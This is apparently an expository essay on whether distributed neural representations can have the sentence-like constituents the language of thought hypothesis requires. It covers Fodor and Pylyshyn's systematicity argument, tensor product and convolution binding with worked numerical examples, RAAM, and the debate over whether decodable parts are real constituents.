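# Compositional structure and stability across contexts in distributed neural representations

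## What a language of thought asks of mental representations

The language of thought hypothesis is the theory that thinking operates on mental representations with a sentence-like structure. These representations have parts, a syntax combines the parts, and the meaning of the whole depends on both. The theory's best-known rivals model the mind as a neural network. In a network, the representation of a cat is usually a pattern of activity over many simple units, and the same units also take part in the patterns for other things. Since 1988, philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued about whether such patterns can have the kind of parts that the language of thought hypothesis requires, which must be able to recur in other patterns with the same meaning. The debate began in human psychology, but it now also bears on what researchers could find inside large language models, which are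 neural networks too.

Porot and Mandelbaum, in their 2025 entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, trace the idea of a mental language to Plato and Aristotle and find its most elaborate medieval version in William of Ockham. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts that the idea then received little attention for some centuries, until the philosopher Jerry Fodor revived it in a 1975 book. Fodor argued at the time that the best psychological theories already assumed a mental language. This language is closer to a computer's machine code or the formulas of logic than to English or Spanish, and thinkers cannot observe it by introspection.

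### Units, vectors and the tools for reading them

A neural network consists of units joined by weighted connections. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, describe what a unit does: it multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a threshold or some other nonlinear function. With inputs x₁ … xₙ and weights w₁ … wₙ, the unit's activation is

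f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ).

The activations of all the units in a layer at one moment form a list of numbers called an activation vector. For a layer of n units, this vector is a point in an n-dimensional activation space. In the transformer, the design behind today's language models, each word or word fragment has its own vector, and a mechanism called attention can add information from other positions to it. So the vector for "bank" can be different after "river" than after "savings".

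A local representation uses one unit for each thing. With three units, John might be (1, 0, 0) and the girl (0, 1, 0). A distributed representation uses the whole pattern across the units. John might be (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) and the girl (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), so no single unit represents John. Russin and colleagues point out that distributed representations have no natural division into parts.

Researchers who study trained networks use "direction" to mean a line in activation space along which some property seems to vary. If v is a unit vector along that line, the dot product a·v measures how far an activation vector a lies in that direction. For example, the activations for "cats" and "tables" would lie further along a direction for grammatical number than those for "cat" and "table".

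A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off a network's activations. The researcher collects activation vectors a for many labelled examples, fits weights w and a constant b so that w·a + b is positive when the property is present, and then tests the classifier on new examples. If it classifies them accurately, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but this doesn't show that the network uses it.

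Researchers can test whether a network uses a direction v by changing its activations while it runs and checking whether the output changes as predicted. For instance, they can replace an activation vector a with a + cv for some scalar c, or substitute a vector from another sentence. If moving the activations along the direction for grammatical number makes a model write "are" where it would have written "is", then something later in the network responds to that direction.

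### What "sentence-like" means

The paper that still sets the terms of the debate came from Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), used "Classical" for theories that make two claims. ("Connectionism" was the usual name for neural-network modelling of the mind.)

One claim of the language of thought hypothesis is that some mental representations are atomic and others are complex. On this view, a complex representation has constituents, which may themselves be atomic or complex, and its meaning is a function of what the constituents mean and how they are combined. Not every part of a representation is a constituent. In Porot and Mandelbaum's example, the thought that the candidate from Trenton has a toupee, "has a toupee" is a constituent but "Trenton has" is not, even though the two words are adjacent.

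The other claim is that mental processes operate on representations by their form. A rule that takes anything of the form P&Q and yields P will work on "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)" just as it works on "A and B". The rule doesn't depend on what the letters stand for.

Fodor and Pylyshyn meant all this literally, as a constraint on brains. There has to be a mapping F from expressions to physical states such that, for any P and Q,

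F(P&Q) = B(F(P), F(Q)),

where B is the same physical relation every time (or one that does the same job). The state for "(A&B)&C" then contains the state for "A&B", and the relation between that state and the state for C is the one that also holds between A and B. The relation need not be spatial, since a computer can scatter neighbouring symbols all over its memory. But the physical structures must be what causes the behaviour. A system that stored well-formed sentences and ran on something else would not qualify.

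Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate the difference with two machines that infer A from A&B. One writes symbols on a tape, and whenever a string of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. The other is a network in which activity at a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The string "A&B" on the tape contains the string "A", whereas in the network only the label has parts, and removing the labels would not change how the network runs. Spreading each node over a thousand units would not give it constituents either, because a pattern can have any number of physical pieces without one of them standing for anything. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore thought the distinction between local and distributed codes was mostly beside the point. They are right that being distributed is different from having constituents, but this does not show that no distributed pattern could have constituents, and later replies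 to them start from this point.

### From what people can think to shared parts

The traditional reason for believing in such structure is productivity. People can in principle think infinitely many thoughts with finite brains. Rules that build complex representations from simpler ones, and that can be reapplied to their own output, would make this possible, whereas a finite stock of unstructured representations would allow only finitely many thoughts.

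Connectionists of the 1980s mostly rejected the premise that human thought has unbounded capacity. David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted that such a capacity is essential to human thinking, pointing to sentences that hardly anyone can follow, like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that other sentences with repeated embedding are easy ("the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat…") and that memory limits explain the hard ones. But nobody can observe an infinite capacity, so they moved on to an argument that doesn't assume one.

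That argument rests on systematicity, the fact that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain related ones. Fodor and Pylyshyn ask the reader to imagine learning English from an enormous phrase book. A learner could master the entry for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry stands alone. No native speaker knows how to say that John loves the girl without also knowing how to say that the girl loves John. Vocabulary, by contrast, does work like a phrase book, since a person can know "cat" and never have heard of a deciduous conifer. The argument then takes four steps.

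1. Sentences have constituents. If English allows the pattern noun phrase, transitive verb, noun phrase, and if "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and "loves" is a transitive verb, then "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" come together, along with "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl".
2. To understand a sentence is, among other things, to have the thought it expresses. So anyone who can understand both sentences can think both thoughts, and thought is systematic as well.
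3. To have a thought is to be in a state that represents something. Connectionists accept this.
4. Something about those states must therefore explain why the capacity for one brings the capacity for the other. If both consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, the explanation is immediate. If each is an unanalysed whole, the connection is a coincidence.

The last step is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how weak the rival explanations are. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the argument beyond language users. An animal without systematic representations might learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but be unable to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. Their claim that animals are not often like this was a conjecture. They apply the same reasoning to inference. Anyone who can infer that John went to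 the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and from a similar sentence with four names, can also infer it from one with three. A network with a separate node for each premise could easily handle two names and four but not three.

A plain set of features can't always distinguish thoughts that differ in structure. Suppose the thought that John loves Mary is the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}. Adding the thought that Bill hates Sally gives {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}, which is also the set for John loving Sally while Bill hates Mary. The set marks Mary and Sally as patients but not which of them is loved and which is hated. Finer features, such as one for being the agent who loves Mary, would fix this case, but Fodor and Pylyshyn reckon that the number of primitive features would then approach the number of sentences in the language. Feature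 sets also leave unexplained the link between the thought that John loves Mary and the thought that Mary loves John, because "John-agent" and "John-patient" are separate primitives that share only their spelling.

### Why shared parts are not enough

The ability to think that John loves the girl goes with the ability to think that the girl loves John, and has no special connection with the ability to think that quarks are made of gluons. Thoughts that come together in this way are related in meaning. Building their representations from the same pieces would not guarantee this. If the piece for "loves" stood for loving in one representation and for being taller than in the other, anyone who could assemble one could still assemble the other, but the two would not be related in meaning.

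Fodor and Pylyshyn also assume what they call the principle of compositionality. Insofar as a language is systematic, a word must make "approximately the same semantic contribution" to each expression in which it occurs. They also need this principle for inference, because "is a brown cow" entails "is brown" only if "brown" means the same thing before a noun as it does after a verb.

Much depends on the word "approximately", but Fodor and Pylyshyn give no measure of how much variation between contexts would be too much. They treat idioms as exceptions and argue that "good" keeps one meaning, with a gap to be filled by the relevant interest. The connectionist Paul Smolensky held that even the representation of coffee varies with what the coffee is in.

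### The dilemma and the replies

Connectionists therefore face a dilemma. If a network's representations lack constituents to which its processes respond, the architecture does not explain systematicity. A modeller can choose to build only networks in which every node for aRb has a counterpart for bRa, but must then explain the mechanism by which nature produces only such networks. If the representations do have such constituents, then according to Fodor and Pylyshyn the network merely implements a Classical symbol system, much as transistors implement a program. They did not object to networks in that role, but they denied that such a network offers a new theory of thinking.

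A 1998 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some connectionists accepted the conclusion and took their models to be accounts of implementation, while others denied either that thought has such lawlike regularities or that the regularities require a Classical architecture. *Systematicity redux* (2009) defends the claim that thought is systematic against those who deny it. An argument about maps casts doubt on the need for a Classical architecture. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* attributes it to David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, who argue that a map showing Boston north of New York has the resources to show New York north of Boston, though maps have no smallest units and nothing like a sentence's grammar. If they are right, systematicity is evidence for structure of some kind, but more support is needed to show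 that the structure is sentence-like.

According to Russin and colleagues, David Chalmers objected that the argument against networks rests on basic features that every network has, including those that implement Classical systems. Everyone agrees that those networks would be systematic, so the argument as stated must contain a mistake.

Kenneth Aizawa argued that the Classical side must also explain systematicity. In his example, retold in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Turing machine that computes over the symbols John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears can represent John's loving Mary without being able to represent Mary's loving John. Compositional symbols alone therefore do not guarantee systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) probably give the best answer in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*.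 A symbolic system can block some permutations only by adding a restriction, such as allowing just one of its terms to come first, and this makes the system strictly more complex. Symbol systems are therefore systematic by default. This claim is weaker than a guarantee, and it makes the comparison with networks one of degree, based on how readily a given network recombines the elements it has after a given training.

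Good behaviour on new combinations alone would not settle whether a system's representations are compositional. Goodale and Mascarenhas describe a language with exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table with four entries handles it perfectly, but nothing in the table explains why all four are there. Russin and colleagues retell a larger example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. A speaker might know what each of the twenty words means or might know 100 separate facts, and nobody could tell which from those 100 sentences. Evans proposed introducing a new name in one sentence, Fz, and seeing whether the speaker also understands Gz and Hz. The other remedy is to look at the speaker's internal states. With people this has mostly been possible only in principle, but in an artificial network every activation can be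 inspected.

The recent dispute over whether networks have met the 1988 challenge is partly about what the challenge was. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni argued in *Nature* in 2023 that a special training regime gives a transformer human-like systematicity. Their network saw examples from small invented languages in which nonsense words stand for coloured discs or for operations on them. For example, "fep" might mean a disc of one colour, and "blicket" might mean "repeat the preceding item three times". One colour word appeared only on its own, and the network then had to use it in a combination. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the model struggles with rules even slightly outside its training range and behaves unsystematically on many problems within it. They add that even success would not have explained systematicity. Russin and colleagues think that modern networks have plausibly escaped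 the first horn of the dilemma, but they take that horn to be a prediction about behaviour.

### Six marks and four requirements

Defenders of the hypothesis have since made it easier to test piecemeal. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town* (2023), list six properties of a language of thought:

- Discrete constituents: "square" can drop out of "pink square object" and leave the rest intact, whereas in a picture one patch shows both the colour and the shape.
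- Role-filler independence: John is the same constituent as lover or beloved, and the role of lover is the same whoever fills it.
- Predicate-argument structure: a predicate applies to an argument, as "smokes" applies to "John", and the result is true or false.
- Logical operators: there are separate symbols for NOT, AND, OR and IF.
- Inferential promiscuity: the representations feed automatic inferences without help from natural language.
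- Abstract content: a symbol can stand for bottles in general, with no particular shape or colour.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues do not treat the six properties as a definition. A representational system may lack some of them and still count, and they predict that the properties tend to occur together. Discrete constituents also do not guarantee a stable meaning. They note that GREEN APPLE and GREEN PEN may both divide cleanly into two constituents, while which GREEN is present depends on whether it is paired with APPLE or PEN.

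The 1988 argument and the newer list reduce to four requirements for judging an actual network. The different ways a network can fail these requirements show that they are separable.

- Reusable parts. A constituent of one representation has to recur in others. A network with unrelated primitives for John-as-agent and John-as-patient fails here, however well it tells the two apart.
- Binding of parts to roles. The system has to keep John's loving the girl distinct from the girl's loving John. An unordered set of JOHN, LOVES and GIRL has reusable parts and no binding.
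- Stable contribution across contexts. A part has a vehicle, the physical pattern that does the representing, and a content, which is what the pattern represents. Vehicle, content and effects on later processing should stay at least approximately the same wherever the part occurs. A GREEN that changes with its noun falls short to whatever extent it changes.
- Processes that respond to the structure. What the system does next has to depend on the parts and their arrangement. Fodor and Pylyshyn raise the case of a mind with structured representations and nothing but association to move it from one to the next; its structure would do no work. A probe could read every constituent off a network of that sort, and an intervention on one of them would leave the output as it was.

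## How one vector can store who did what to whom

Suppose a network with two units represents John as (1, 2) and Mary as (3, 1). The simplest way to represent both people is to add the vectors, which gives (4, 3). But the order of addition does not affect the sum, so "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" are both represented as (4, 3). Adding a vector for "loves" does not help, because it changes both sums by the same amount. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) gives a similar example with numbers. A network that has to reverse the sequence 2, 1, 7 cannot work from the sum of the three number vectors, because 2, 7, 1 has the same sum.

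Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, in *Distributed Representations*, accepted that a whole cannot be the sum of its parts. They proposed that the network first combine each part's identity with its role. The whole would then be the sum of these combined patterns, perhaps with some extra features of its own. The pattern for John-as-agent would be quite different from the pattern for John and would not contain it. The network would also have to get from John and the agent role to John-as-agent and back again. They sketched the wiring for this but gave no formula.

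Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that in a 1987 version of this idea, John-as-agent and John-as-patient share only their spelling. They added in a footnote that finer features would still fail in some cases. For example, a feature for being the agent who loves Mary does not help to distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary". Even without finer features, a thousand words in ten roles would require 10,000 unrelated primitives, while a rule for combining words with roles would need only 1,010 vectors. Their objection applies to primitive features, but not to a rule that computes the pattern for John-as-agent from a vector for John and a vector for the agent role.

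### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, supplied such a rule, in work that began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper. It treats a structure as a set of fillers in roles. The string "aba", for example, has a in first position, b in second and a in third. Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. Their binding is the tensor product f⊗r, the grid of numbers that results from multiplying every element of f by every element of r. The representation of the whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

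s = f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + … + fₙ⊗rₙ.

In a network, this takes one binding unit for each pair of a filler unit and a role unit. Each binding unit multiplies the activities of its two units. If the binding units also accumulate activity over time, the network can add one binding after another to the same grid.

The example of John and Mary omits the verb and uses (1, 0) for the agent role and (0, 1) for the patient role. Each matrix has a row for each filler unit and a column for each role unit. John⊗agent has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and Mary⊗patient has the rows (0, 3) and (0, 1). Their sum, which represents "John loves Mary", has the rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). "Mary loves John" is represented by the sum of Mary⊗agent and John⊗patient, which has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). The two sums differ even though they are built from the same four vectors.

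Recovering a filler from the matrix is called unbinding. To find the agent, the network multiplies the matrix by the agent vector, taking the dot product of each row with (1, 0). The matrix for John's loving Mary gives (1, 2), which is exactly the vector for John. The other matrix gives (3, 1), the vector for Mary.

With these roles, the method amounts to reserving one pair of units for the agent and another for the patient. Hinton and his co-authors used the same arrangement to represent chimpanzees liking onions, with the chimpanzee pattern in an agent module and the onion pattern in a patient module. Its drawback is that a network with n such modules can hold only n fillers. If the role vectors are themselves distributed, every unit can help store every binding, and the number of bindings has no such sharp limit.

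Another special case complicates the reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Suppose the fillers are local as well, with one active unit each. Every binding unit then stands for a single pair such as John-as-agent, which is just the kind of feature they objected to. Nor does spreading John over many units necessarily make his two patterns overlap. The dot product of two bindings is

(f⊗r)·(g⊗q) = (f·g)(r·q),

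so if the agent and patient roles are orthogonal (their dot product is zero), John-as-agent and John-as-patient are orthogonal too. They are related because one operation makes both of them from the same John vector. A network with that operation needs only the patient vector to go from representing John as agent to representing him as patient. A network with the same patterns of activity but no such operation would still be open to the objection.

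### Roles that overlap

Now let the patient role be (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the agent role (1, 0). The matrix for John's loving Mary then has the rows (2.8, 2.4) and (2.6, 0.8). Multiplying it by the agent vector, as before, returns (2.8, 2.6), which is John plus 0.6 times Mary. The 0.6 comes from the dot product of the two roles. In Smolensky's general formula, the filler of role j intrudes on the answer for role i with a relative weight of

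(rⱼ·rᵢ) / (rᵢ·rᵢ).

The error matters here, because (2.8, 2.6) is closer to Mary than to John. The distances are about 1.6 and 1.9.

The remedy is to read a role with a different vector from the one that wrote it. The dual vector for the agent role has a dot product of 1 with the agent role and 0 with the patient role. The vector (1, −0.75) meets both conditions, since 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. Multiplying the matrix by it gives

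(2.8 − 0.75 × 2.4, 2.6 − 0.75 × 0.8) = (1, 2),

which is John again. For the patient role the dual vector is (0, 1.25), and it returns Mary.

The same method works for any number of roles. If uᵢ is the dual vector for role i, then multiplying s by uᵢ gives the sum of the terms fⱼ(rⱼ·uᵢ), which equals fᵢ because all the other terms are zero. Dual vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The proof places no condition on the fillers, so recovery is just as exact for a filler that has never been in that role before, as systematicity requires.

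A role space with N dimensions has room for only N independent vectors. Smolensky calculated the intrusions that result when a system draws any number of role vectors at random and unbinds with those same vectors. For unit-length vectors, the average size of an intrusion is √(2/(π(N − 1))), or about 0.08 when N is 100. The expected intrusions add up to the size of the correct answer at about 13 bindings when N is 100, and at about 126 when N is 10,000. These figures are pessimistic because the calculation adds up the sizes of the errors, but errors of opposite sign partly cancel. Each added binding contributes only a small intrusion, so performance declines gradually as the structure grows.

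Because bindings add, replacing John with Bill as the agent always changes the total by (Bill − John)⊗agent, whoever the patient is. Zhang and McCoy use this to explain why the vector for the sequence 2, 1, 7, minus the one for 3, 1, 0, plus the one for 3, 5, 0, equals the one for 2, 5, 7. Smolensky had described the same property as a limitation. The vector for the string "by" always equals "ay" plus "bx" minus "ax", so once a linear memory has learned responses to three of these strings, its response to the fourth is determined. This is a defect in a memory meant to store arbitrary associations, but it seems more like an advantage in explaining systematicity. A nonlinear network reading the same vectors could respond to the fourth string independently.

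### Structures inside structures

If the only roles are agent, verb and patient, and the network adds two clauses together, the sum doesn't show which patient goes with which verb. Fodor and Pylyshyn found the same confusion in sets of features. Smolensky gives an example with pairs of letters, where if roles are positions, "ab" together with "cd" is indistinguishable from "ad" together with "cb".

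Roles defined by context, such as "has b on its right", separate those two cases but can lose other information. If a letter's role consists only of its immediate left and right neighbours, the strings "aaa" and "aaaa" contain the same set of bindings, so even exact unbinding cannot recover which string was stored.

A more general solution is to bind a whole clause to a further role. Still leaving out the verbs, "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" becomes

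(John⊗agent + Mary⊗patient)⊗effect + (Bill⊗agent + Sally⊗patient)⊗cause.

Mary and Sally now belong to different clauses, and swapping cause and effect changes the total. The method can therefore also handle the sentences with "because" that the finer features could not. Each number in the result is the product of three numbers, one from the filler and one from each of two roles.

In a tree where every branching point has two branches, a leaf's role can be its path from the root. In the tree (a (b c)), a is on the left, b is on the left of the right-hand branch, and c is on the right of that branch. Smolensky proved that one fixed linear transformation takes the vector for any such tree to the vector for its left-hand branch, and another does the same for the right-hand branch. Joining two trees into a larger one is also linear. A network can therefore extract a whole branch at once by multiplying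 the tree's vector by a fixed matrix, whatever the branch contains. It can also check in one step whether a given item occurs anywhere in the tree. Much like Classical rules, these operations depend on where things are in the structure, not on what they are.

Each added level of binding multiplies the number of units needed. With 100 numbers for a filler and 10 for a role, one level takes 1,000 units, two levels take 10,000 and four take a million. Bindings at different depths are also hard to combine. In "Bill thinks that John loves Mary", the binding for Bill involves one role while the bindings inside the clause involve two, so the grids have different sizes and the network cannot simply add them. According to Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, Smolensky suggested a hard limit on depth, for instance four levels.

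### Keeping the vector the same size

Plate preferred a kind of binding whose output is no longer than its inputs. Circular convolution combines a role vector c and a filler vector x, each with n elements, into a vector t whose elements are

tⱼ = c₀xⱼ + c₁xⱼ₋₁ + … + cₙ₋₁xⱼ₋ₙ₊₁,

where the subscripts wrap around, so that after 0 comes n − 1. For n = 3, the first element is c₀x₀ + c₁x₂ + c₂x₁. The operation takes the n² numbers of the tensor product and adds them up along diagonals, which leaves n totals. A bound pair is the same size as a single item, so it can itself serve as a filler in a larger structure.

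In the two-unit example, convolution with the agent role (1, 0) leaves a filler unchanged, and convolution with the patient role (0, 1) swaps its two numbers. The vector for "John loves Mary" is now (1, 2) + (1, 3) = (2, 5), and the vector for "Mary loves John" is (5, 2). The two thoughts still have different vectors, but each vector has two numbers instead of four.

Recovery is only approximate. Unbinding uses circular correlation, which gives

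yⱼ = c₀tⱼ + c₁tⱼ₊₁ + … + cₙ₋₁tⱼ₊ₙ₋₁,

again with subscripts that wrap around. Correlating (2, 5) with the agent role returns (2, 5), which is John plus an unwanted (1, 3). The system then needs a clean-up memory, which holds the vectors of all known items and replaces a noisy vector with the one most like it. Here the closest is John, as it should be. But John's loving John comes out as (3, 3), which is closer to Mary. Two units are far too few for the method to be reliable.

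With long vectors the errors become predictable. Plate draws the elements of every vector at random, with mean 0 and variance 1/n. Binding c to x and then unbinding with c returns, for each element of x,

(1 + ξ)xᵢ + ηᵢ.

The factor 1 + ξ is the sum of the squares of c's elements, which is close to 1 because the variance of ξ is 2/n. The term ηᵢ comes from all the other products, and its variance is about 1/n, the same as that of the elements of x. Even with only one pair stored, each recovered element therefore contains about as much noise as signal. *Linearithmic Clean-up for Vector-Symbolic Key-Value Memory with Kroneker Rotation Products* (2025) calls clean-up essential for this reason. Clean-up can succeed because it compares whole vectors. The recovered vector's dot product is near 1 with the right item and near 0 with an unrelated one, and the random variation in both shrinks as n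 grows.

The vector holds enough information to recognise its contents but not to reconstruct them accurately. In Plate's example, identifying three pairs drawn from 1,024 possible items takes slightly less than 60 bits. A vector of 512 elements can store the pairs comfortably, though Plate grants that this is an inefficient use of 512 numbers. The noise increases with the number of items stored, and *Geodesic Flow Matching for Denoising High-Dimensional Structured Representations* (2026) states that the increase is directly proportional. The number of items a vector can usefully hold grows in proportion to its length.

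Nesting makes the noise harder to remove. The clean-up memory can restore a clause only if the clause is already stored there. The system must keep decoding a new clause, still noisy, until it reaches words that are stored. The noise is therefore worst for new thoughts with several levels of structure, which are the kind the argument from productivity is about.

*A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) points out that circular convolution also gives the same result in either order. If a system encodes positions in a tree by combining one vector for "left" and one for "right", then left-then-right and right-then-left get the same vector. To distinguish them, the system has to use different role vectors at each depth, or some other operation whose result depends on order.

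Vector symbolic architectures are a family of methods that bind and add long vectors in this way, and several use simpler operations than Plate's. *In-memory factorization of holographic perceptual representations* (2022) uses vectors of +1s and −1s and binds them by multiplying matching elements, which keeps only the main diagonal of the tensor product. Binding (+1, −1, −1, +1) to the role (+1, +1, −1, −1) gives (+1, −1, +1, −1), and multiplying by the role again returns the filler exactly, because every element of the role squares to 1. If the vector also holds a second pair, that pair adds noise to the result, and the system again needs clean-up. Since this multiplication also ignores order, the method adds a permutation, which shifts a vector's elements along to produce a vector unlike the original. A system can mark an item's position by the number of times it shifts the item's vector.

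Other variants are meant to reduce the noise. One builds a matrix from one vector and multiplies the other vector by it. *Lempel-Ziv Networks* (2022) reports that this kept retrieval more accurate than convolution when a vector held many pairs. The same paper describes a correction to Plate's method that allows accurate unbinding with up to 100 times as many pairs. The correction rescales every complex number in each vector's Fourier transform to a magnitude of 1. Correlation then undoes convolution exactly for a single pair, so only the other pairs contribute noise.

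### A code learned by training

In all of these methods the binding operation is fixed in advance. Pollack, in *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations*, had a network learn one. Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory, or RAAM, has a compressor that turns two vectors of k numbers into one vector of k numbers, and a reconstructor that turns the result back into two. For a left-hand vector a and a right-hand vector b, the compressor computes

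p = σ(La + Rb + d),

where L and R are learned matrices, d is a learned constant vector, and σ squashes each number into a fixed range. The same item has a different effect on the left than on the right because a different matrix multiplies it. Without the squashing, this would be a tensor product representation with one role for each side, shrunk to k numbers by a learned matrix.

To encode "the small dog", the compressor combines the vectors for "small" and "dog", then combines the vector for "the" with the result. The reconstructor reverses these steps, and a separate test determines when it has reached a word and should stop. Training adjusts both halves of the network so that the reconstructor recovers each pair the compressor combined. Because the compressor produces the phrase vectors, the targets the network must learn to reproduce change as its weights change.

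In one experiment, Pollack trained a network with ten hidden units on seven trees of grammatical categories. The vectors it produced for phrases of the same type resembled each other, although its training data did not label the types. One hidden unit distinguished sentences from most other phrases. But the network could represent only 32 trees beyond those in its training.

A larger network with 16 hidden units learned to encode nested sentences such as "Pat thought that John knew that Mary loved John". It could represent all 16 combinations of who loved whom among John, Mary, Pat and "man". Pollack then trained a second network to turn the vector for "X loved Y" into the vector for "Y loved X" without unpacking it into its parts. After learning 12 of the 16 cases, the second network got the other four right. This shows that a network can compute with the compressed code, though four test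 cases with familiar names are weak evidence for a general rule.

There is no theorem on when such a memory will work, and Pollack had no formula for its capacity. Plate complained that learning was slow and that success on new items and structures was highly variable. *Exploring the Symbolic/Subsymbolic Continuum* (Blank, Meeden and Marshall, 1991) describes one small enough to inspect. It encoded the eight possible three-letter sequences of A and B in two hidden units. It decoded six correctly but returned BBB and BAB with A as the first letter. The result also depended on the arbitrary vector from which each sequence started. Starting from (0.25, 0.25) gave the six correct sequences, while starting from (0, 0) gave only four. In a network with a third hidden unit, the starting vector no longer mattered, so these failures were probably due to too few hidden units.

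### What a trained network would have to find for itself

Smolensky's theorems show that patterns of activity can store who did what to whom, that a system with enough units can recover this information without error, and that linear operations can act on the stored structure. Plate's method does much the same in a vector of fixed length, but the recovered information is noisy. These results don't settle whether the recoverable parts count as constituents in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense.

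The constructions do not show that a network would learn such a code. Smolensky chooses the roles, and Plate chooses the random vectors and the binding operation. Even Pollack's network learns only how to compress a tree, because a conventional parser has already grouped the words.

*Emergent latent symbol systems in recurrent neural networks* (2013) describes a network that learned to identify the objects a sentence referred to. In each trial, it received a description of two to four coloured objects, one property or relation at a time, and then a sentence about them as an unbroken stream of speech sounds. It succeeded on new sentences and scenes. The researchers conclude that it had learned to store the scene by multiplying, adding and permuting vectors, as some vector symbolic architectures do. Their clearest evidence comes from a simplified version of the network, whose structure makes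 those operations easier to see. The scenes were also simple, with only 27 kinds of object. The result makes it plausible that training can produce a binding scheme, but it doesn't show that networks trained on ordinary text learn one. Researchers have since begun to test this by fitting tensor products to the activations of trained language models.

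## Whether parts that can only be decoded are real constituents

When a tensor product network represents John's loving Mary, a further multiplication can recover the vector for John. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991), a reply to Smolensky that first appeared in 1990, Fodor and McLaughlin argued that this does not make John a constituent. Their argument is about tokens, the actual occurrences of a symbol. Nobody can write "John loves Mary" without writing "John", and by their definition one expression is a Classical constituent of another only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". In a tensor product network, only the sum of the vectors has to exist. Fodor and McLaughlin called the parts of that sum imaginary, which would mean that they cannot cause anything.

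Whether the parts are missing from the sum depends on the roles. With (1, 0) for the agent and (0, 1) for the patient, the matrix for John's loving Mary had the rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). Its first column is (1, 2), the vector for John, so John's pattern is physically present on the agent's two units. With the overlapping patient role (0.6, 0.8), the rows were (2.8, 2.4) and (2.6, 0.8), and neither column is the vector for John or for Mary. The objection therefore applies to overlapping roles, which are also the ones that make the code more than a set of reserved slots.

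A related objection is that a vector has no unique decomposition. Binding (2.8, 2.6) to the role (1, 0) and (2.4, 0.8) to the role (0, 1) gives the same four numbers. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replies that the same is true of strings. Somebody could divide "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", and the words are its parts only because of the way a system treats spaces. A network's wiring can favour one decomposition in the same way. The decomposition into John and Mary is also preferable for a reason that doesn't depend on the wiring. If Bill replaces Mary as the patient, only one filler changes on that decomposition, but both columns of the matrix change. Treating the columns as the parts would therefore imply that the agent had changed too.

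The claim about causes is harder to assess. Aydede points out in *Language of Thought* that Fodor and McLaughlin hardly argue for it and seem to find it obvious that a process can't respond to constituents that aren't there. If so, one working example would refute them.

### Two ways to build a whole from parts

The philosopher Tim van Gelder accepted that the parts are missing but denied that this is a defect. His *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* distinguished two styles of compositionality. In the concatenative style, a whole contains tokens of its parts, as a written sentence contains words. In the functional style, reliable general processes build the whole from its parts and can recover them from it, but the whole need not contain them.

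A code based on prime numbers is compositional in the functional sense. Suppose John is assigned the number 5 and Mary the number 3, and "X loves Y" is represented by multiplying 2 raised to X's number by 3 raised to Y's number. "John loves Mary" is then 2⁵ × 3³ = 864, and "Mary loves John" is 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. Neither numeral contains the digit 5 or 3, but factoring 864 still shows who loves whom.

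Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, concedes that symbols of this sort have no symbolic parts, but doubts that a mind could think with them. He imagines little clerks who write mental sentences on blackboards. When space runs out, they replace each sentence with a short abbreviation, which they must expand before they can draw a conclusion from it. Suppose they follow the rule that if they want some X, and there is some in container Y, they should find Y. The rule covers sugared coffee in a cup and tools in a hardware store, but the clerks can apply it only if they can see what fills the places of X and Y. Without expanding the abbreviations, they would need a separate link from each one to each conclusion, which is the mere association that distributed codes were meant to improve on.

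The prime code fits this description. Multiplying 864 by 9/4 gives 1944, which swaps the lover and the beloved, but the factor 9/4 works only because John's number exceeds Mary's by two. Other pairs need a different factor, so whoever makes the swap must first find out who the two people are. If every functional code were like this, van Gelder's distinction would describe a way of storing thoughts, and reasoning would still take place in a language of thought.

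### Turning active sentences into passive ones

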